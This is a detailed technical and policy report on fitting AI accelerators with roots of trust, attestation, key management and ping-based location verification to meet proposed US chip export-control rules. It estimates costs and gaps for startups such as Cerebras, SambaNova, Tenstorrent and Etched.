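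Cerebras could instead put the key in a separate security chip elsewhere in the system. This would work poorly for a graphics card, because a smuggler could move the card to another server and leave the security chip behind to answer pings. A Cerebras wafer would be much harder to use outside its own machine, because it needs specialised power delivery and cooling. A key that identifies the whole system might be good enough at first, though a determined state could presumably build a replacement for the rest of the machine.

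SambaNova's accelerators work alongside Intel processors, so the security could go in the host server. The host could run the location software and sign the replies with its own key, with no change to the RDU. The weakness is again that someone could remove the accelerators without moving the host. The host could check that something in its slots still behaves like an RDU, but without a key in the accelerator it could not tell the original from a substitute. To guard against substitution, inspectors could seal the server and check the seals, but this would require more visits.

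Several of these companies now expect their chips to share computing jobs with another vendor's. SambaNova proposes that Nvidia GPUs process a user's prompt while its own RDUs generate the answer. Cerebras and AWS plan to combine the CS-3 with Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator in a similar way. The GPUs in such an installation might be able to prove their own location, but this would not be evidence that the accelerators in the neighbouring rack were still there. A level 2 rule would still require an identity for each exported accelerator, and the verifier would have to handle signatures from more than one company.

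Rojas describes Tenstorrent's architecture as open, and open hardware appeals to customers partly because they can change how it works. If they can also change the firmware, ordinary secure boot would take that freedom away. Tenstorrent could instead let modified firmware run and have the root of trust record its digital fingerprint. The verifier could then see that the customer had altered the firmware and decide whether to accept the result. This would be enough to verify identity and location if the small piece of code that answers pings stayed locked, but not to enforce a limit on use, because the owner could remove the limit from the firmware.

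The June amendment does not settle who must provide the mechanism when a chip contains a licensed processor design. If a Korean company puts Tenstorrent's design into its own chip, the Korean company decides what surrounds that design, including where the device key goes and which factory writes it, so it would be the natural party to provide the mechanism. Licensees might want a ready-made security component with the processor design, and Tenstorrent could then sell them something that would otherwise be only a compliance cost.

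"We built one architecture and sell it at every size," Keller said of Tenstorrent, according to Dina. The amendment would cover the company's servers but perhaps not its smaller products. If Tenstorrent used the same chip in both, it would avoid designing a second one but would add the security hardware, and its cost, to products that did not need it.

### The likely gap for each company

In the table, "not established" means that company announcements and press coverage do not show whether the feature exists. The gaps are estimates based on each company's products and customers. The level 2 estimates assume that the current chips have no protected key, which may be wrong.

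| Firm | Size | Exports | Documented security features | Level 1 gap | Level 2 gap | Level 3 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Core revenue of $940–960 million forecast for 2026; 708 staff at end of 2025 | About 63% of 2025 revenue billed abroad; licences for the Emirates | Security conditions in export licences; root of trust not established | Small: already has anti-diversion duties | Key for each wafer or system, perhaps in the CS-4 | New hardware and packaging |
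| Groq | $650 million raise in 2026; most staff now at Nvidia | Earlier installations in Saudi Arabia; value not established | Not established | Small for its own data centres; larger if old equipment changes hands | Mostly Nvidia's task for new racks | Mostly Nvidia's task |
| SambaNova | Valued at $11 billion; revenue undisclosed | Saudi and Japanese customers; value not established | Not established | Moderate: needs cooperation from customers who own the systems | Key in the RDU, since one in the host is weaker | New hardware and packaging |
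| Tenstorrent | Valued at $6.2 billion | Not established | Not established | Moderate: may have to trace servers through many buyers | Key in the chip and locked code for pings; unclear duty for licensed designs | New hardware, and limits on firmware changes |
| Etched | Valued at $21 billion; over $1 billion in contracts | Not established | Not established | Small while it has few customers | Respin or next generation | New hardware and packaging |

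## Building a root of trust and attestation into an accelerator

A startup whose chip has no protected key would have to build a root of trust into its next accelerator to meet a level 2 mandate. It would need to invent little, because chip designers have built roots of trust for years and a small company can license one or download one for free. Most of the work is connecting the root of trust to the rest of the chip and checking that nobody can bypass it.

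### Deciding which attackers to resist

Engineers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack the chip and with what access and money. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An American cloud company has little reason to tamper with its own machines. A smuggler has a strong reason but wants to avoid detection, while a state that has seized a thousand accelerators may not mind being detected. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware usually cannot withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

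For an export rule, a startup should probably worry most about attacks that are easy to repeat across many chips. A firmware bug that lets one owner forge replies lets every owner do so with almost no extra work. Cutting into a die to extract its key yields only that chip's identity and may ruin the chip, so a smuggler with 5,000 accelerators would have to repeat the job thousands of times. A level 2 design can leave some of the most expensive physical attacks for inspectors to catch, but it has to stop software attacks and cheap electrical ones.

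### Choosing a security block

A root of trust usually contains a small processor, cryptographic circuits, key storage and some memory. Rambus sells a security processor that can run its own network software, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Commercial vendors tend to negotiate licence fees in private, so startups have no reliable public price to budget with. The open designs Caliptra and OpenTitan have no licence fee.

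A root of trust adds almost nothing to the cost of an accelerator's silicon because it takes up so little of the chip. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post from Microsoft, which co-founded the project, gives the complete Caliptra 2.1 subsystem 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and handling keys. Ansari describes another security circuit with about 9,000 gates and 40,000 transistors. At the same ratio, Caliptra's logic would take some 7 million transistors, or 0.01% of the H100's 80 billion, though its memory would add to this. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* cites an engineer who put a version without recovery functions at well under one square millimetre on a 7-nanometre process, while a large accelerator die measures around 800 square millimetres.

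### Protecting the key and starting the chip

The device key must survive power cuts and stay unreadable to everything outside the root of trust. Designers commonly store it in fuses, one-time switches that a test machine sets during manufacture. The alternative is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that regenerates the secret from small manufacturing differences between chips, so the chip stores no copy while it is off. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the regenerated secret still passes through wires and registers, where an attacker with a fine enough probe might read it.

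A company that adopts a free block still has decisions to make. The integration guide from the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts Caliptra, has settings for which part of the chip may access the fuses and where random numbers come from. Thales, which sells key-management equipment, lists a requirement that the seed for each device secret come from a random number generator whose source of randomness meets a US government standard. A weak generator might let an attacker guess the keys of a whole production run.

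Secure boot starts with a short program fixed in the silicon. The root of trust runs it while keeping the other processors stopped, and goes through these steps:

1. It loads the next piece of firmware from memory and computes its digital fingerprint, or measurement.
2. It checks that the designer signed that firmware.
3. It compares the version number with a minimum stored in the chip, which prevents the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.
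4. It records the measurement and lets the firmware start.

Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on the second step. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which can make an invalid signature pass. One defence is to repeat the check and compare the results. Building such defences is specialist work, but a startup can avoid much of it by using Caliptra, whose circuits and firmware the CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt without modification.

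The startup still has to extend attestation to the rest of the accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, according to Petrie and Aarne. A startup's chip may have fewer, but if any of them loads unmeasured code, the chip's owner could hide altered firmware there and the attestation would still look correct.

### Answering a verifier

Two published standards cover much of the attestation exchange. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, ties the chip's keys to its firmware. If S₀ is the device secret and F₁ is the first piece of replaceable firmware, the root of trust computes

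S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(F₁))

where H produces the fingerprint and KDF is a one-way function that turns its inputs into a new secret. The chip then hides S₀ until the next restart. The following piece of firmware gets S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(F₂)), and so on. Changing one byte of F₁ changes S₁ and every secret after it, so altered firmware cannot obtain the keys that belonged to the original. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), a security review of Caliptra, notes that other parts of a chip can use Caliptra's DICE functions to draw on the same device identity.

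SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, standardises the messages between the verifier and the chip. The two agree on a version and a signature method, and the chip supplies its certificates. The verifier then sends its random number and receives the signed measurements. A startup can reuse existing code for DICE and SPDM, but it must publish the correct fingerprints for each firmware release. Without that list, the verifier would have measurements of the chip's firmware but could not check whether the designer had approved it.

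These messages usually travel through the server's main processor and the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the accelerator. The driver doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it cannot forge the signature. It does have to be fast, because each millisecond of delay from the driver or the signing circuit during a location check adds about 100 kilometres to the radius of the area where the chip could be.

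If the chip measures its own distance from the landmark servers, it would also need to authenticate them. Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the operator of a private data centre could otherwise impersonate the servers and make the chip appear to be nearby. Authenticating the servers is one use for a security processor with its own network software.

### Closing the debug ports

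Engineers use debug ports to stop a new chip's processor and read its memory, and the factory uses other circuits to load test patterns and check the results. In a finished product, an attacker could use the same ports and circuits to expose the device key or bypass secure boot.

Designers usually control access to the debug ports with fuses that record the chip's life-cycle stage. The ports are open during testing and close when the chip enters its production stage. If a customer returns a faulty accelerator, the designer can reopen them with a signed command, ideally after the chip has erased its secrets. Caliptra supplies a debug-unlock procedure, but the startup must connect every port on the chip to it, including those in blocks licensed from other suppliers. If the startup closes the ports too early, its engineers will struggle to diagnose faults in the first chips.

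### Checking that nobody can get around it

A free root-of-trust block saves the most on verification. Caliptra's contributors publish their tests and results, outside firms check parts of the design mathematically, and Microsoft paid NCC Group to assess version 0.9. None of this covers the block's connections to a particular accelerator. For example, if another processor rewrote the firmware in memory after the root of trust had correctly checked it but before it ran, the chip would send a valid signature for firmware it was not running.

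Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that such mistakes are hard to avoid. It surveyed 604 people, 320 of them on custom-chip projects. Only 5% of the custom-chip respondents said their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification took about half of project time, most projects ran late, and security was one of the reported causes of respins. Siemens sells verification tools and so has an interest in alarming its customers, but SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* also says that the first version of a complex chip rarely goes into production.

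The table divides the work for a typical project, based on common practice in chip design. The exact split depends on the block.

| Step | Available from others | Left to the startup | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Published examples, consultants | Deciding which attacks to resist | Security architecture |
| Security block | Commercial and open designs | Connecting power, clocks and memory | Digital chip design |
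| Key storage | Fuse circuits, random number generators | Setting access rules | Circuit design, cryptography |
| Boot code | Code supplied with the block | Start-up order for the rest of the chip | Low-level firmware |
| Measurement and signing | Signing tools | Covering every processor, approving releases | Firmware, key custody |
| Attestation | DICE and SPDM code | Certificates and approved fingerprints | Network protocols |
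| Debug ports | Unlocking logic | Finding and closing every route | Chip testing |
| Verification | Tests for the block itself | Tests of every connection to it | Verification, attack testing |
| Host and driver | Standard libraries | Passing on messages quickly | Systems software |

Published figures for the staff needed are lacking, but as an illustration, eight engineers working for 18 months at $400,000 a year each, with overheads, would cost $4.8 million. For comparison, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process costs $725 million to develop, including $154 million for verification. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* notes that this assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse. Most startups would presumably spend far less, so security would take a larger share of their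 budget. Finding the eight engineers could be harder than paying them, because the work requires experience in both cryptography and chip design.

### What a late start costs

Masks cost more with each manufacturing generation. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* estimated that a full set costs more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and would approach $40 million at 3 nanometres. HCLTech, which sells chip-design services, puts a 3-nanometre set at more than $20 million in *Generative AI and custom silicon*. On these estimates, a 3-nanometre set would cost roughly four to eight times as much as the illustrative security team, not counting any sales lost to the delay.

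Although respins are common, a startup can't count on using one it needs anyway to add a forgotten root of trust. Engineers try to fix faults by changing only the wiring layers so that they can reuse most of the masks. A new security block needs new transistors, which require a nearly full set of new masks, and the company would have to repeat much of its verification.

### Signature methods that no update can replace

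A startup that adds a root of trust now has to choose a signature method that will last. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The agency was particularly concerned about the root of trust and firmware signatures, because buyers may be unable to change either after purchase and might have to replace the equipment (NSA, 2026).

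Quantum computers were not the only reason for the urgency. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so a chip designer cannot tell from the statement whether its signature method is affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

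An attacker who could work out private keys from public ones could impersonate a smuggled accelerator without opening it. The designer's firmware-signing key would be more valuable, since the attacker could use it to sign false firmware and load it onto every chip that trusted that key.

Firmware updates could fix some of this after sale. DICE derives its keys from a random secret using one-way functions, which known quantum attacks weaken far less than they weaken today's common signature schemes. New firmware could derive a post-quantum signing key from the same secret, provided the designer certified that key before anyone could forge signatures from the old one. But no update can change the signature check in the fixed boot code, so if that check accepts only a broken scheme, the startup has to replace the chip.

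Caliptra 2.1 includes circuits for ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, so a new design can use it without a separate licence. An ML-DSA signature at the strength the NSA requires takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature it would usually replace, so the startup has to allow for more memory and longer messages.

Relying on a single new signature method would also be unwise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the Claude Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system used HAWK, but a designer who had fixed it in silicon early would have had to start again. The NSA wants systems to have enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms later. A sensible precaution for the boot code is to require valid signatures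 from two methods based on different mathematics.

The NSA's advice matters most to companies that want to sell accelerators to the US military or intelligence agencies, which face a deadline of 1 January 2027 under the NSA's new set of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A startup exporting to Malaysia would not have to meet this deadline, but it would take a considerable risk if it taped out a chip in 2027 that could check only the older signatures.

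### Three starting points

A company whose chip already has a device key and secure boot can do most of the work in firmware. Its engineers write the code that answers location checks, sign it and send it to customers. This could take months and needs no new masks. The company must match each chip's public key to a record of sale, and may have to register chips in the field if it kept poor records. Customers must also install the update, and those who run their systems offline may be slow to do so. Firmware cannot be more secure than the hardware it runs on, so a chip with no defence against voltage attacks will still have none after the update.

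A company that has not yet taped out its design has the most options. It can place the root of trust on the main die, where the connections are hardest to tamper with. If the main die is nearly finished, the company could use a separate small die in the same package, or a security chip on the circuit board, and accept weaker protection for the signals between that chip and the main die. The cost is mainly engineering time, probably a few million dollars on the assumptions above. The company should decide early, because the root of trust affects how every other processor starts and how the factory tests the chip.

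A shipped accelerator with no key is much harder to bring into compliance. The startup could add a security chip to the server in one of two convenient places that Petrie and Aarne discuss. One is the server's management module, which often plugs into a standard socket and is easy to replace, but it is not on the main data path and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The other is a replacement network card, which would handle the traffic between machines. Amazon already substitutes its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. As with a key in the host server, the startup would also need seals or inspections to show that the original accelerator was still there.

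Researchers are looking for ways to recognise a chip without a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified GPUs by their hardware characteristics and re-identified them with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The method might one day help with older accelerators, but a startup would have to show that it worked on its own architecture, across thousands of chips and as they aged. Mark Tehranipoor of Caspia Technologies told Semiconductor Engineering about a different approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly contact one another and detect if one is missing. This would reveal the theft of a single server but not the removal of the entire group. Until such methods mature, an audit is more dependable for these chips.

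### Why level 3 costs more

Level 2 hardware must store a secret key securely and sign messages, while Level 3 hardware must also keep working when a well-equipped owner tries to break it open, or disable the accelerator when the owner breaks a rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that many of the necessary components already exist in ordinary computing, but that adapting them to AI governance and protecting them against tampering needs more research.

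CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, particularly tamper evidence and tamper resistance. Ansari cites the same range for on-chip metering. CNAS was writing about companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which already had many of the features it wanted. A startup with no security team would probably need longer, unless it could buy the difficult parts.

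Some ways to limit use are cheaper but weaker. The research organisation RAND, in work that Ansari summarises, noted that the H100 already has counters for its operations and data transfers, and that a designer could tie limits on these counts to a licence. In one RAND scheme, a GPU whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari considers the counters the weakest basis for metering because they were made for debugging and firmware can access them.

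The stronger design is the tamper-proof enclosure from the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees papers. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a conductive mesh or other sensors would detect an intrusion, and a battery would keep them running when the power is off. The enclosure could permanently disable the accelerator by applying a voltage surge or igniting a small charge of heat-producing material, so a false alarm could destroy a very expensive machine.

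Heat makes the enclosure even harder to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the barrier without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Makers of cryptographic processors have long sold tamper-responsive enclosures, but by Petrie and Aarne's count, only four such devices held the highest US government rating in 2025, and none was an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

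Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if a regulation required it.

The post-quantum problem is worse for the level 3 design with 10,000 security blocks, which uses elliptic-curve signatures and stores its public keys in permanent memory. If someone learned to forge those signatures, an owner could issue their own licences, and nobody could change the blocks.

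Prototypes have covered only parts of the system. Petrie and Aarne mention one that checks an accelerator's workload using high-resolution measurements of its power consumption. They also describe software from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that uses existing security hardware to sign a record of how a developer trained a model, though such a record cannot prevent misuse. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that, for features built into new accelerators, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until chips without them are no longer used in frontier AI development.

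Startups that sell whole machines, such as Cerebras and Etched, may have an advantage because they already control the design of the hardware around the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures, around a server tray or a rack, to be quicker to develop because they do not need to fit closely around a particular chip. But replacing a failed part in a sealed rack would require breaking the seal, so the company would have to include spare accelerators and keep the rack running when some accelerators fail.

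## Managing keys and running a verification service

A chip's signature is of little use unless someone has recorded which key belongs to which chip and a server can still check the signature years later. This work begins at the packaging plant and continues until the last chip's final owner scraps it. A startup could skip most of this work if it met a level 1 mandate through inspections or declarations, but not if it used pings or faced a level 2 mandate.

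### The life of one key

One of the 500 accelerators that the Californian startup sells to the Malaysian data centre has just reached a packaging contractor's test station. A factory in Taiwan made its silicon. The finished chip has a root of trust but does not yet have an identity.

The startup could generate the device key on its own computers and send it encrypted to the test station, or it could have the chip generate the key. The second method is safer because the key never leaves the root of trust, so a dishonest technician cannot copy it. The chip writes the key into its own fuses and outputs only the matching public key.

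The test station then sends the public key and the chip's serial number to a signing server, which returns a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The key that signs certificates should sit in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that signs requests without releasing the key. If the startup keeps the HSM in California, a network failure can stop a test line in Asia, but if it puts the HSM in the contractor's plant, another company's staff can physically access it. A common compromise is to lock a root key in a safe at the startup's own site and use it to authorise a short-lived, lesser key at the plant.

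The contract with the packaging plant has to cover who may enter the test room, who keeps the logs and what happens to rejects. Suppose the plant writes keys into 520 chips and 20 fail later tests. Those 20 may still hold working keys with valid certificates, so the startup must cancel the certificates and make sure the plant destroys the chips. Cerebras could avoid much of this negotiation because it does its final packaging and testing at its own site.

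When the startup sells a chip, it records the buyer and the intended location with the chip's public key. If the Malaysian company resells the chip in 2029, somebody has to update that record. The new owner will want to erase the old owner's secrets, but the certificate from the plant stays the same, so a verifier still recognises the chip. Caliptra also lets an owner add a random value and derive a further identity from it.

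The startup signs every firmware update with a separate key, also kept in an HSM. It has to keep publishing the fingerprints of older versions it still accepts, because customers do not all update on the same day.

If somebody extracts the device key, the startup revokes the key's certificate, and verifiers learn of this from an online status service. According to documentation from Intel, which offers its own attestation service, a customer who checks Nvidia GPUs on a local server still needs Nvidia's service for the approved fingerprints and the certificate status. A startup would have to run a similar service even if it never verified chips itself.

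At the end of a chip's life, the startup marks its certificate as retired. It should ask for proof, such as a recycler's record or a message the chip signs as it disables its own key, because a smuggler could falsely claim to have scrapped the chip. A customer or regulator could also reasonably ask the startup to deposit its records and signing keys with an outside custodian, so that its chips remain verifiable if the startup fails or, like Groq, loses most of its engineers.

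The table shows what each task would typically require. The division of roles follows common industry practice, though a very small company might combine several of them.

| Task | Secure facility | Staff | Outside contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the root key | A safe or vault, with a backup at another site | Two or three trusted people, a few days a year | Perhaps a custodian |
| Provisioning | A locked room at the plant | Someone on call whenever the test line runs | Packaging or test contractor |
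| Signing firmware | An HSM, which the startup can rent from a cloud company | Working hours, plus emergencies | Cloud company |
| Recording sales and resales | A well-protected database | Working hours | Distributors and buyers |
| Publishing fingerprints and certificate status | An ordinary data centre | Someone on call at all hours | Hosting company |
| Retirement | None | Working hours | Customers and recyclers |

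Very little of this requires someone at a desk around the clock. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people once holidays are included, or $2 million a year at the $400,000 per engineer assumed earlier. A startup would more likely have its existing engineers take turns being on call, which costs far less but requires several engineers who understand the system.

### What a leaked key would cost

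A leaked device key compromises only one chip, so the startup can revoke one certificate and carry on.

A leaked certificate-signing key is more serious, because an attacker could use it to certify a key on an ordinary computer and pass the computer off as an accelerator. The startup can limit the damage if it reliably recorded its chips' public keys during manufacture, since the attacker's key will not be on that list. It would still have to issue new certificates for every chip that relied on the leaked key.

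A leaked firmware-signing key endangers every chip that trusts it. Attestation offers some protection because the verifier can detect firmware whose fingerprint is not on the approved list. This works only if the attacker cannot also forge the list, so the startup should sign it with a different key.

In 2023, hackers published firmware-signing keys stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, along with keys for a secure-boot feature that relies on data fused into the hardware. MSI could not simply replace the fused data in computers it had already sold.

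The cost of recovering from a leaked signing key depends mostly on whether the designer planned for a leak. Suppose a startup has sold 5,000 accelerators at $20,000 each. If the boot code also accepts a spare key, the company can sign new firmware with the spare and have each chip permanently disable the leaked key. Six engineers working for two months would cost $400,000. A smuggler would refuse the update, but the verifier would then detect outdated firmware, a possible sign of smuggling. If the boot code accepts only the leaked key, replacing every chip would cost $100 million at the sale price. These figures are illustrative, but the difference is large enough to justify a spare key, which adds almost nothing to the design. In either case, Commerce might stop trusting replies from the affected chips until the startup had fixed them.

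### How timing locates a chip

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the Malaysian chip within about 1,000 kilometres of a landmark server in Singapore. The true distance is smaller, because some of the 10 milliseconds went on computing the signature and passing through network equipment.

For smuggling, the verifier mainly wants to know that the chip is not in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply over fibre in less than 19 milliseconds. Any faster reply clears the chip of being in China. A chip in a Kuala Lumpur data centre, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, should easily reply within that limit. Radio and satellite links can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so a verifier who suspected that a chip was using one would lower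 the limit to about 13 milliseconds.

Verifying location is much harder in Taiwan than in Malaysia because parts of mainland China are less than 200 kilometres from Taipei. To rule out the mainland, a landmark in Taipei would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds. A slow driver that adds 2 milliseconds does no harm in Malaysia but would make a chip that really is in Taipei fail the check. A later implementation outline from IAPS recommends especially dense landmarks near China and North Korea. For sites close to a border, it suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning, which needs an antenna at the data centre.

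The outline also uses a statistical method to get a more precise location than the speed of light allows. Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, developed the method partly for blockchain networks, whose participants can have a financial reason to lie about where they are. It works as follows:

1. The landmarks ping one another. Since they know the distances between them, they can estimate how far away a machine is likely to be for any given delay, using a curve that about 95% of the observed distances fall below.
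2. Several landmarks each ping the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, which suffered least from congestion.
3. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a distance and signs the result.
4. The system combines the distances into a region where the chip probably is. It can do this even if some of the landmarks are faulty or dishonest.

This gives a smaller region but a weaker guarantee, because the curve reflects ordinary, congested traffic. IAPS warned in a 2024 study that a smuggler could use dark fibre (private cable without other users' traffic) to get faster replies than the curve predicts, which would make the chip seem closer than it was. The chip still could not seem closer than the speed of light permits, so a regulator would do well to clear chips using the physical limit and use the curve only to decide which ones to investigate further.

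IAPS's outline cites research in which 80 landmarks were enough to locate machines in Europe to within 100 kilometres, and a study in the United States that used 450 for similar precision. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Pings can therefore usually show which country a chip is in, but they cannot distinguish between two neighbouring data centres or show who is renting the chip.

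### What the service needs

The servers are the easy part of running a verification service. A startup can rent landmark servers from cloud companies, ideally in data centres that connect directly to its customers' internet providers, because private networks between cloud sites can add delay. If five landmarks each pinged 500 chips 20 times a day, they would handle 50,000 replies a day in total, which is a trivial load.

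The software is harder. Under IAPS's outline, the server's main processor relays the signed replies but must never be able to copy the accelerator's credentials. The startup has to write and maintain the relay program, recalibrate the landmarks as networks change, and run a reporting server that compares each result with the chip's intended location.

The customer also has to configure its data centre's firewall to allow pings from the landmarks, since corporate firewalls usually block incoming pings. A cloud company might do this in an afternoon. A bank or government laboratory that bought its own machine to keep its data off the internet might refuse, and the startup would then need to send inspectors.

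Most of the continuing cost probably comes from following up doubtful results. Internet traffic in some countries passes through a neighbouring country, which can make a chip look far away when it is where it should be. IAPS proposes comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. Staff would then check the messages' route and ask the internet provider about it. If the result still looked wrong, someone would have to call the customer and perhaps visit the site. The final US rule may also require the startup to report failed checks to Commerce, which would give it less freedom to drop a doubtful case.

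### Two estimates of the cost

IAPS's 2024 estimate of under $1 million over several years is now mostly of historical interest. It predates the Chip Security Act and comes from an introductory study that left several technical questions open, including where to put the landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* treats the figure as the possible cost of a firmware update for Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia says can already gather the necessary data.

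The estimate assumes that much of the staff is already in place. If "several years" means four, $1 million comes to $250,000 a year, which is less than the assumed cost of one security engineer and would not cover an on-call team or investigators. Nvidia could give the work to people it already employs, but a startup might have to hire people to do it.

CSET's September 2026 study is more thorough. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and modelled, for each, the cost of pings and of physical inspections and the number of diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

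This is strong evidence in favour of pings for a regulator choosing a system for the whole market, but it is less helpful to a small designer deciding what to build. CSET says the advantage of pings over inspections grows as more chips are deployed. Landmarks cost about the same whether they check 500 chips or 500,000, while the cost of inspections depends on the number of sites. If a visit costs $15,000 and each site needs four a year, a startup with two foreign sites would pay $120,000 a year for inspections, about half the $250,000 a year for a ping system implied by IAPS's upper figure. The two methods would cost the same at roughly four sites, and inspecting 40 sites would cost $2.4 million a year.

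Apart from cost, the methods differ in how quickly they can expose smuggling. A chip that stops answering daily pings attracts attention the next day, while a smuggler has three months to act between quarterly visits. But a startup without a protected key in its chip would have to pay for new hardware before it could use pings. Both estimates look much more attractive for a company whose chips can already sign a reply.

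CSET's assessment of the alternatives could matter more to startups than the cost comparison. CSET considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several forms of geolocation, and found that only physical inspections and pings met all four of its criteria, because the rest were not secure enough. For example, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that someone could use AI to fake the video for a remote inspection. CSET would let companies choose a method at first, but only from those that meet the criteria. If Commerce took this advice, it would probably reject the simple declarations that the June amendment allows, and a startup would have to choose between physical inspections and pings.

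### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has already built much of what a verification service needs, though it first presented the product as a way to keep data centres running smoothly. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs' temperature, power use and errors. The company stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

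The finished service, Fleet Intelligence, runs a small open-source program on each server, according to Nvidia. The program can read data from the machine but cannot change its settings. For attestation, it collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the fingerprints Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. The customer sees a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request, and the service is free.

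Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper data-centre GPUs, which include the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it supports attestation only on the newer two. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, since Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says that the attestation process for a single Blackwell GPU is identical to Hopper's. Many of the chips already smuggled are Hoppers, and Fleet Intelligence cannot currently confirm their identity by signature.

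Nvidia's technical description explains how the service checks identity and firmware but not how it establishes location. The dashboard groups machines into zones that customers enrol as being in the same place. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the system also uses communication delays. If the location came only from what the customer entered, the service would only attach a signed identity to the customer's own declaration, which is stronger evidence than a spreadsheet but weaker than a timed reply.

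On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a service that then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not announce a start date or specify which GPUs the requirement covers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects the requirement to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore in particular.

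Customers have a reason to install Fleet Intelligence even without a mandate, because it warns them about failing hardware. A startup could likewise add location checks to the monitoring software it probably already supplies. It could study Nvidia's open-source program, but it would need its own attestation service and fingerprints. It is also unlikely to match the staff Nvidia has for this work, which now includes a national security team led by a vice president who reports to the chief executive.

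### Letting a third party run the servers

CSET wants a certified third party to run the landmark and reporting servers mainly because designers have a conflict of interest. A designer that reports its largest customer for a suspicious ping may lose that customer, and a startup with only two foreign customers has more to lose than Nvidia does. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be Commerce, the designer or a trusted third party. A startup would benefit most if Commerce or a third party took on this role, since the startup would no longer have to trace its chips through a chain of buyers.

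Shared servers would also remove most of the fixed cost of pinging, because one network of landmarks could serve every designer if their chips all answered in the same format. GeoComply is one possible operator. Its *Location verification for export controls* advertises such a service to companies that need to track hardware after shipment, though GeoComply, as a vendor, has an interest in the mandate.

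Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips at scale would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The infrastructure objection seems overstated, since the operator can rent its landmark servers and the checks need only the data centre's cooperation. International cooperation matters more when a ping looks wrong and somebody has to enter a building in another country. A certified operator might arrange this more easily than a startup, but Commerce would probably still have to ask the local government for help.

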